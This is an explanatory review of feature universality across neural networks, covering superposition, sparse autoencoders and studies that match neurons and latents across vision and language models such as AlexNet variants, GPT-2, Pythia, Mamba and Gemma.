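# Feature universality and representational convergence across neural networks

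## What it means for two networks to learn the same features

Feature universality is the claim that different artificial neural networks learn the same individual features. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the presence of stripes in a photograph. Representational convergence is the related claim that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable. Both claims concern networks trained separately, from different random starting points (seeds) and often with different architectures or data. Researchers have found a good deal of similarity between such networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists cases across seeds, network sizes and architectures, and even between image and text networks. It also argues that this similarity matters to theorists because behaviour that many systems share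 should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them.

Two networks can be similar in several ways. They can share features but differ considerably in how far apart they place the same inputs, or they can give the same answers by different steps. It is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of similarity for evidence of another, so the terms need some care.

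### Layers, activations and features

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the layer's activations, one for each neuron. A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces at a given layer for a given input. To compare networks over many inputs, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

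Suppose network A sorts photographs into horses, tigers, zebras and lions, and one of its middle layers has only two neurons. One is active when the animal has hooves, the other when it has stripes. A horse produces the activations (1, 0), a tiger (0, 1), a zebra (1, 1) and a lion (0, 0), and the later layers can identify the animal from those two numbers.

Features rarely correspond to single neurons this neatly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a feature more generally as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons of a layer. The representation of an input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. In network A, the direction for hooves is (1, 0), the direction for stripes is (0, 1), and the representation of the zebra is their sum.

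There is less agreement on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the third, though they admit it is slightly circular. It also assumes some universality, since a property that appeared in only one network would hardly qualify. The looser definition used here, a property that a network encodes, leaves open whether any other network encodes it too.

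### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to encode five features in two neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks arranged all five like the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then interferes a little with the others, but a nonlinear function can filter out most of the interference as long as few features are active at once. Large layers have far more room for superposition because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

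*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes what looks like a case of this in a working network. One layer has a neuron that detects cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover the dog feature, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, and researchers have tried to undo it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained, the encoding and decoding steps are

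$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + W_d\, f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Each number in $f(x)$ is the strength of one dictionary entry, or latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises the sum of the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given input.

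Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and many of the latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But a latent need not be a feature that the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model really consists of such features or the dictionary is just a convenient description, but they treat the reappearance of similar latents in other models as a reason to favour the first view.

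### The universality claim

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form, as one of three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks whose workings researchers can read off and test. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

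Olah and colleagues compared their list of claims with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that they had seen in several vision networks. They still thought the question was very important. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could make something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope those models stopped changing every year.

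### Four senses of "the same"

Two networks might represent the same individual features, arrange inputs in the same geometry, have interchangeable representations, or use the same algorithm. Even in the animal classifier, two networks can match in one of these ways but not in another.

Suppose that the activations of the two-neuron layer come out of one weight matrix and go straight into another. Now build a network B by rotating A's activations through 45 degrees. If $Q$ is the rotation matrix and $h$ the activation vector in A, then B has the activations $Qh$. To compensate, multiply the next weight matrix $W$ by the reverse rotation $Q^\top$. The next layer of B then receives

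$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = W(Q^\top Q)h = Wh,$$

which is exactly what it receives in A. The two networks give the same answer to every photograph that anyone could show them. A third network, C, is a copy of A with the stripes neuron multiplied by ten and the outgoing weight of that neuron divided by ten, so its answers are the same as well.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B (rotated) | Network C (stretched) |
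|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Tiger | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 10) |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 10) |
| Lion | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

**Individual features.** Whether two networks share features can depend on whether one compares neurons or directions. In B, one neuron measures hooves minus stripes and the other measures hooves plus stripes. Over the four photographs, neither has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any neuron in A, so the two networks' neurons do not match. Their directions match perfectly, however, because B has a direction for hooves and a direction for stripes, each a combination of both neurons.

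Superposition causes the same problem without any rotation. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features, with the networks in each pair differing only in their seed. The networks with 32 neurons represented nearly all 64 features, but the two networks in a pair distributed them differently across their neurons. Almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network whose mix of features correlated with its own above 0.5. When Longon and colleagues compared SAE latents instead of neurons, the match between the 32-neuron networks rose close to its maximum.

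Rotated copies of full-scale models also exist. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotated the internal activations of Llama 2 language models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, because rotation removes extreme values and makes the numbers easier to store in 4 bits. Rounding to 4 bits reduces accuracy slightly, but the rotation alone does not change the output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this works despite the nonlinear functions inside each block. The block's input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinear function acts, and its output weights reapply it.

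Some operations rule out a free rotation. If a ReLU acted directly on B's activations, it would turn the tiger's −0.71 into zero and spoil the copy. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes individual neurons special. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, also singles out a direction because it subtracts the average activation across neurons.

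**Geometry among inputs.** Two networks agree in this sense to the extent that they place the same inputs close together. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so A and B agree completely. In both, the zebra is equally far from the horse and the tiger. In C, the zebra is ten times as far from the horse as from the tiger, so C's geometry differs from A's even though both have the same features on the same neurons. The platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that capable models will converge, is mainly a claim about geometry.

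Researchers disagree about whether a difference like the one between A and C should count. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument by Raghu and coauthors that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear transformation, since the next layer could reverse it without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and coauthors objected that training is sensitive to such transformations. They added that with more neurons than inputs, such a measure would treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. They think a measure that ignores rotations and reflections captures the practical differences better.

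Two networks can also have matching geometry but different features. A network D, trained on photographs in which horses and zebras always stand on grass and the big cats never do, could have a neuron for grass in place of A's neuron for hooves. D would give exactly the same numbers as A on the four photographs, but the two would differ on a photograph of a horse in a stable. Olah and colleagues raise the same worry about correlated neurons, giving the example of a fur-texture detector and a detector for whole dog bodies, which might fire on nearly the same images.

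Another test is whether B's later layers still work when they are given A's activations. They fail if the activations are fed in directly, because A's activation for a horse, (1, 0), represents "some hooves and a negative amount of stripes" in B's coordinates. If the rotation is applied first, the swap works perfectly. The swap also works with C, despite its different geometry, if the connecting map multiplies the stripes neuron by ten. Researchers call this model stitching, and in practice they train the connecting map. Success shows that the later layers can use what the other network supplies, but not that the features are the same, because D's activations would pass the test on any set of photographs where grass and hooves appear together.

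Two networks can share a feature but compute it with different algorithms. One network might identify a zebra by combining hooves with stripes, while another might start from stripes and rule out tigers by their orange fur. Both could have a zebra neuron that fires on the same training photographs, but only the second would mistake a white tiger for a zebra. Similarly, Olah and colleagues describe a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways and then merges the two, whereas a cruder network could respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

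Accuracy does not distinguish such cases. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They turned these procedures into 600 transformers (the type of network behind current language models), all at least 96% accurate. Sun and Toneva count two high-level descriptions as equivalent, at a chosen level of detail, when every network that implements one also implements the other. The level of detail matters for A and B, which perform different multiplications but run the same algorithm at the level of "combine hooves with stripes".

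### Distillation, and why sameness would be useful

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) popularised a form in which the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, not just its top answer. For example, a teacher is far more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both mistakes are unlikely, and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match a larger network, which made 67. Another student, which never saw a 3 during distillation, still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a correction to a single output setting.

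For language models, the outputs are usually probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), although a student can also train on text that the teacher wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a newer approach in which the student writes the text and the teacher guides it along the way. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

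Interpreting a model takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. If a student shared its teacher's concepts, researchers could study the teacher once and reuse the findings on every student. Sun and Toneva propose the reverse, using work on a small model to explain an equivalent large one.

How much work on one network can be reused on another depends on the sense in which the two are the same. Suppose A is the teacher, B is its student, and researchers have built a stripes monitor that reads A's second neuron. If they move the monitor to B unchanged, it gives 0.71 for both the tiger and the horse, so it can't tell them apart, even though B has a stripes direction. A rotation would fix the monitor. If the student resembled D, a hooves monitor would seem to work but fail on a photo of a horse indoors. An explanation of how the teacher recognises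 zebras carries over only to a student that runs the same algorithm.

The basic training signal does not determine which kind of student one gets, because distillation of this kind compares outputs, and A, B and C have identical outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much hidden representations can vary in two-layer linear networks that give the same outputs. They chose weights that solved a classification task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. The solutions with the smallest weights, however, all have the same geometry and differ only by rotations and reflections. To assume shared concepts, one therefore needs some reason to think that training favours particular solutions among the many that give the same answers.

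## Matching individual neurons, from curve detectors to language models

Under the strictest version of feature universality, most neurons in one network would have a counterpart in another that responds to the same inputs. Researchers usually look for counterparts by running both networks on the same data and correlating the activations of each pair of neurons, one from each network. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron can match one whose activations are ten times as large.

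### Four networks with different seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four closely followed the design of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, and differed only in their random seeds. Each labelled about 59% of the validation images correctly.

Each network has five convolutional layers, in which a neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Li and colleagues recorded the activations over the whole validation set and compared each neuron with those in the same layer of another network. They paired the neurons in two ways. One method matches each neuron with its most correlated counterpart, so several neurons can have the same partner. The other gives every neuron a different partner and maximizes the total correlation across all pairs.

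For many neurons, both methods chose the same partner. With repeats allowed, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Judging by the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly, the best pairs looked like near copies, while the neurons with the lowest correlations had no real counterpart. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much weaker match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent human faces while the other network might use five, which would leave the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner.

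The first layer matched best and the fourth worst:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Correlation can miss more complicated relationships, so the researchers repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

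### Shared subspaces and privileged bases

A neuron with no single counterpart might still correspond to a combination of several neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from the neurons in the same layer of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, a map that used an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons predicted almost as well as one that could use them all. In the first layer, a map that used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons balanced accuracy and sparsity well. The maps for the three higher layers predicted poorly even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

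They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the basis vectors. A subspace here is the set of all mixtures of the activity of a group of neurons, and the basis vectors are the individual neurons. Networks A and B from the animal example are related in this way.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave this idea a precise definition and got a much less favourable result. They list a neuron's activations on all the test inputs as one long vector $z$. A group of neurons $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in another form an exact match if their vectors span the same subspace, so that each neuron in either group is a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. They form an approximate match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

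$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,|z_x| \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

and likewise for every neuron in $Y$. At a tolerance of 0.3, for example, the other group must account for at least 91% of each neuron's squared activity.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so each pair of layers has a single largest match. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the neurons and keeps removing any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce. Wang and colleagues also searched for matches that do not break down into smaller ones. Many matches between single neurons would mean that the networks were similar in detail.

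Wang and colleagues trained groups of five classifiers with different seeds, using the VGG and ResNet architectures, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In most convolutional layers the largest match contained few neurons, and in deep networks it contained almost none. Matches were larger in layers near the input and in layers near the output of accurate networks, though small matches were rare even there. The researchers attribute the larger matches to the data and the labels, which the networks share.

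The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' evidence for small shared subspaces consisted of average prediction errors from the first two layers. Wang and colleagues' later test is pass or fail for each neuron, and every neuron that fails makes it harder for the rest to pass. They left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was a poor measure.

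Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that individual neurons matter even if separately trained networks do not settle on the same ones, and that an arbitrary rotation of a layer does not work as well. They took a small image classifier and applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinear function. Then they froze that layer, retrained the later ones and moved on to the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the network did about as badly as if the rotated layers had kept random weights.

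So the neurons form a privileged basis, but there is more than one good basis. Brown and colleagues measured the best one-to-one neuron matching between pairs of ResNets and found that it hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. In other architectures, the matching improved considerably when both networks started with the same two frozen blocks of layers. Which neurons a network learns therefore seems to depend partly on the output of its early layers.

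### Curve detectors

A high correlation does not show what a neuron detects. Olah and colleagues first established what certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect, then looked for similar neurons in other networks. Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation.

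Four of their seven tests examine how the neurons respond to images. An image optimised to activate one of the neurons contained curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected orientation, and those that activated it moderately had flatter or slightly misaligned ones. Artificial drawings gave the same result, while straight lines and sharp corners produced little response. As the researchers gradually rotated an image, one neuron became inactive and the next in the family became active.

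The other three tests concern the weights. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along an arc so that each detects a piece of the curve at the correct angle, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve neurons as expected. Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand according to this explanation. The resulting curve neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

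Together these tests are strong evidence that the neurons detect curves rather than something that accompanies them, although Olah and colleagues could not rule out a rare second stimulus. The evidence that the same neurons form in other networks is much weaker. The researchers show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The researchers also saw such features in models trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

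These comparisons are qualitative, and Olah and colleagues give no match rate. They thought the ideal test would be to find the same features across several layers of many models and check that the same weights connect them, but they did not do this. Both features also belong to early vision, where neurons match best, so the comparisons don't show whether a dog-head detector recurs as reliably.

### Rosetta neurons

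The networks in these comparisons were all convolutional image classifiers. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for common neurons in eight vision models with more varied architectures and tasks. One was trained on class labels, one on captions and three without labels. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN-2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, a generator produces a set of images (1,600 in one experiment), which the other models then process. The researchers compare the activation maps of the generator's neurons with those of every other model's neurons, and keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five nearest neighbours. The paper defines a match as one generator neuron and a partner in each of the other models. The matched neurons respond to object contours, object parts and colours, among other things.

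The models have such different tasks that a shared training goal can't explain all the neurons they have in common. But the criterion is relative, so two neurons can be each other's nearest neighbours without being very similar, and the most similar pair in any two networks always passes. Interpreting the matches therefore requires knowing how many pairs would pass by chance.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

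Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a stricter criterion. They compared five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in seed. For each neuron in the first model, they computed correlations with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. With so many candidates, the best one will correlate somewhat by chance, so they subtracted a baseline. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

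$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models and $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in model $m$. The barred term is the same quantity after a random matrix has mixed the neurons within each layer of $m$. A neuron thus scores well only if it resembles individual neurons in the other models much more than it resembles random mixtures of them.

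Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 met this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers had chosen favourable conditions by comparing models with the same architecture and data, so they expected these figures to be a rough upper bound for models that differ more.

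The 1% is not directly comparable with the 83% of first-layer neurons that matched in the AlexNet-style networks, because the networks are of different kinds and the GPT-2 threshold applies after subtracting the baseline. For example, a neuron whose best counterparts correlate with it at 0.7 would fail if the baseline from random mixtures were 0.25.

The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a single letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to a token's position in the text, or to grammatical features such as negation. Still others respond to topics, including medicine and places in Canada.

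Universal neurons also differ statistically from other neurons. Their values before the nonlinear function are usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a neuron that detects one uncommon thing. The values of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the model's output. Some raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the model, but those that lower them outnumber them at the very end. This pattern was consistent in all five models, so models trained from different seeds have neurons with similar functions at similar depths, even though few individual neurons match. One neuron in the last layer barely changes the relative scores of tokens but makes the model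 less certain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found that such neurons act through the final LayerNorm, which then shrinks all the scores.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks universal neurons in five GPT-2 models through training. These neurons appear early and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% remain universal at subsequent checkpoints. Although universal neurons are few, removing them significantly increases the model's loss, and those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect on its predictions.

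### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the share of universal neurons might fall as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested a version of this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), using language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They compared models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, and counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour.

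The number of these Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth is not just a result of having more neurons to compare.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective with scale and more specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. For instance, Dravid and colleagues used one neuron from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

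### How superposition hides shared features

It is tempting to conclude from these match rates that most features differ between networks. But suppose that two networks encode exactly the same features, all independent and equally variable, and that each neuron responds to the sum of several. If one neuron responds to $m$ features and another to $n$, with $k$ in common, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

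Two neurons that each respond to four features and share one have a similarity of only 0.25. A neuron that responds to a single feature reaches just 0.5 with a neuron that mixes this feature with three others. Few neurons might therefore pass the threshold, even though both networks represent every feature. Longon and colleagues found something similar in their toy networks.

Superposition can also make subspace matching fail. Suppose two networks each encode the same 64 features in a layer of 32 neurons. Ignoring nonlinearities, each neuron is a weighted sum of 64 signals, so each layer spans only 32 of the 64 dimensions. If the layers span random 32-dimensional subspaces, one layer can account for only about half of the squared activity of a neuron in the other. The two layers would hardly match at any tolerance below about 0.7.

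Dravid and colleagues explain their results in terms of superposition as well. In their model, the importance of the feature with rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is high if the feature dominates one neuron and zero if it is thoroughly mixed with others. The network maximises the total of importance times $\log(1 + s_r)$, so making a feature purer has diminishing returns. The sum of the scores cannot exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, $N$. The best allocation is

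$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for all less important features. The cutoff $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features pure enough to produce matching neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

The model correctly predicts that matched neurons become purer with scale while the others remain mixed. However, it assumes that the networks share the same features. Some unmatched neurons could instead encode features that the other network lacks, and correlations between neurons can't distinguish the two explanations. A low match rate is therefore only weak evidence against shared features, but it isn't evidence for them either.

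Further progress requires comparing directions rather than individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) shows that looking only at neurons can miss features even in the best-studied case. InceptionV1's curve neurons leave gaps at some orientations, but SAEs trained on the model's activations contained latents for curves in several of these gaps. A "double curve" neuron, which responds to two very different orientations, combined two separate curve latents and a third that responded to both orientations. The third became weaker as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, so it may have been an artifact of the SAE. These are selected examples, not a systematic survey. Still, anyone comparing InceptionV1 with another network neuron by neuron would have concluded that InceptionV1 had no detectors for the missing orientations.

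## Matching sparse autoencoder features across language and vision models

Once two networks each have a sparse autoencoder, researchers can compare latents instead of neurons. They usually look for latents that are active on the same text. They can't compare the latents' directions directly because the two networks have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions.

### Pairing latents by their activations

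The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on each model.
2. Run both models on the same text and record every latent's activation at every token.
3. Correlate each latent in the first SAE with each latent in the second.
4. Pair each latent in the first SAE with the most correlated latent in the second.
5. Repeat the pairing with a random dictionary, to see how high the correlations would be by chance.

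Suppose that model A's SAE has latents for Arabic script, chemistry and physics, while model B's has latents for Arabic script, science in general and equations. Their correlations might be:

| | B: Arabic | B: science | B: equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Arabic | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A: chemistry | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| A: physics | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The Arabic latents clearly match. A's chemistry and physics latents both pair with B's science latent, so B's SAE may have merged two topics that A's SAE separates. The best correlations average 0.73, and at a threshold of 0.5 the match rate is three out of three. But if each latent in B can have only one partner, physics has to pair with equations, at a correlation of 0.46, and the match rate falls to two out of three, though the models are the same. In practice, the random baseline matters more than in this example, because a latent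 may have half a million candidates instead of three.

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. They matched each of 4,096 latents from the first model to its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Where the correlation was low, the models might have had different features, or the SAEs might have divided the same features differently.

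Latents that are active on the same text could still have different effects. In a one-layer model, each latent directly raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues compared these effects and found that they often differed. The two models' latents for Arabic script had activations that correlated at 0.91 but effects that correlated at only 0.23. In another pair, both latents responded to "pone", which stands for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their effects correlated negatively.

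Most of this disagreement seems unimportant. Both "pone" latents strongly promote the dot that comes next in the citation, and their other effects are small and fall on tokens that were already implausible. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each latent's activation by its effect on the token that came next. By this measure, latents with similar activations generally helped to predict the same tokens. The measure works only for one-layer models, because later layers in a deeper model could use two matching latents in different ways.

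Bricken and colleagues also found latents for regions such as Australia and Canada, similar to the region neurons that researchers had already found in a model trained on images and text. They found nothing that clearly corresponded to that model's emotion neurons.

### A transformer and a Mamba model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has the same tokenizer and training data. A transformer's attention mechanism can use information from any earlier token, whereas Mamba keeps a running state that summarises the text so far and updates it at every token. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then searched all the Mamba layers for the best counterpart of each Pythia latent over a million tokens.

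They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with itself using a second set of SAEs:

| Comparison for Pythia's latents | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia with another seed | 0.73 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.68 |
| Random dictionaries | under 0.20 |

The average best correlation was well below 1 even between SAEs trained on the same model. Changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.04 more than changing the seed. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlations with Mamba and with the second Pythia were within 0.05 of each other. Matches tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth. Neurons matched far less well, with an average best correlation of 0.29.

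The latents that match best, with correlations near 1, are mostly simple and typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of Pythia's latents, the more complex ones had lower correlations with both Mamba and the second Pythia. For example, one Pythia latent responds to particular kinds of intellectual works, while its best counterpart in Mamba, with a correlation of about 0.36, responds to long words related to books, videos and events. These could be two versions of one feature that vary in strength from example to example, or two different features. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation.

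Because of this ambiguity, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. It is also a problem for moving a monitor from one model to another. The features that match most reliably are words and punctuation, while a monitor for deception, for example, would probably depend on something much more complex.

The researchers then asked whether the two models also use the same algorithm for a simple task called induction. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, a language model tends to predict "Lovelace" next. Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the second head uses that record to locate "Lovelace" and copies it as the prediction.

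Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the equivalent in Mamba. They ran the model on an altered text, such as one with a different surname, inserted some of the resulting activations into the original run, and measured how much this weakened the correct prediction. The running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. A small convolution just before this state mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and this convolution combined the first name and surname into one entry that the model could look up later. Both models therefore store each token together with its predecessor and retrieve the pair when the predecessor appears again.

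The one difference is that Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, at the token *after* "Lovelace", and Wang and colleagues do not know why. They also had no quantitative measure of how similar the circuits were. Still, this is evidence that two quite different architectures can learn the same algorithm, at least for a task this simple.

### How the paired latents are arranged

Two models that both have latents for joy, rage and Tuesday may also both place joy closer to rage than to Tuesday. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of similarity in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, using several pairs of related models, including two sizes of Pythia and several versions of Gemma. They paired latents by activation, then compared their directions.

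Lan and colleagues first filtered the pairs, typically keeping about 20% of them. They removed latents that activated most strongly on padding, end-of-text markers, spaces, line breaks or punctuation. They also removed pairs whose latents had no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. They then stacked the directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, one for each model, with paired latents in the same row.

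They compared the matrices with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, $U_A$ and $U_B$. It then looks for a weighted sum of the columns of each that correlate as strongly as possible across the paired latents:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(U_A a,\ U_B b).$$

It repeats this for further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations to get the score. A score near 1 means a linear map could turn one arrangement almost exactly into the other, even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is stricter. It lists the distances between all pairs of latents within each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Rotating one model's space does not affect the score, but stretching it unevenly does.

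Comparing layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B gave an SVCCA score of 0.70 but an RSA score of only 0.195. Both scores were below 0.01 when the same latents were paired at random. So the two arrangements are clearly related, but mostly through a linear map that changes distances. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer showed no significant similarity.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that share a subject. For 24 latents about emotions in the two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For latents about countries in two Gemma models, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference was not statistically significant.

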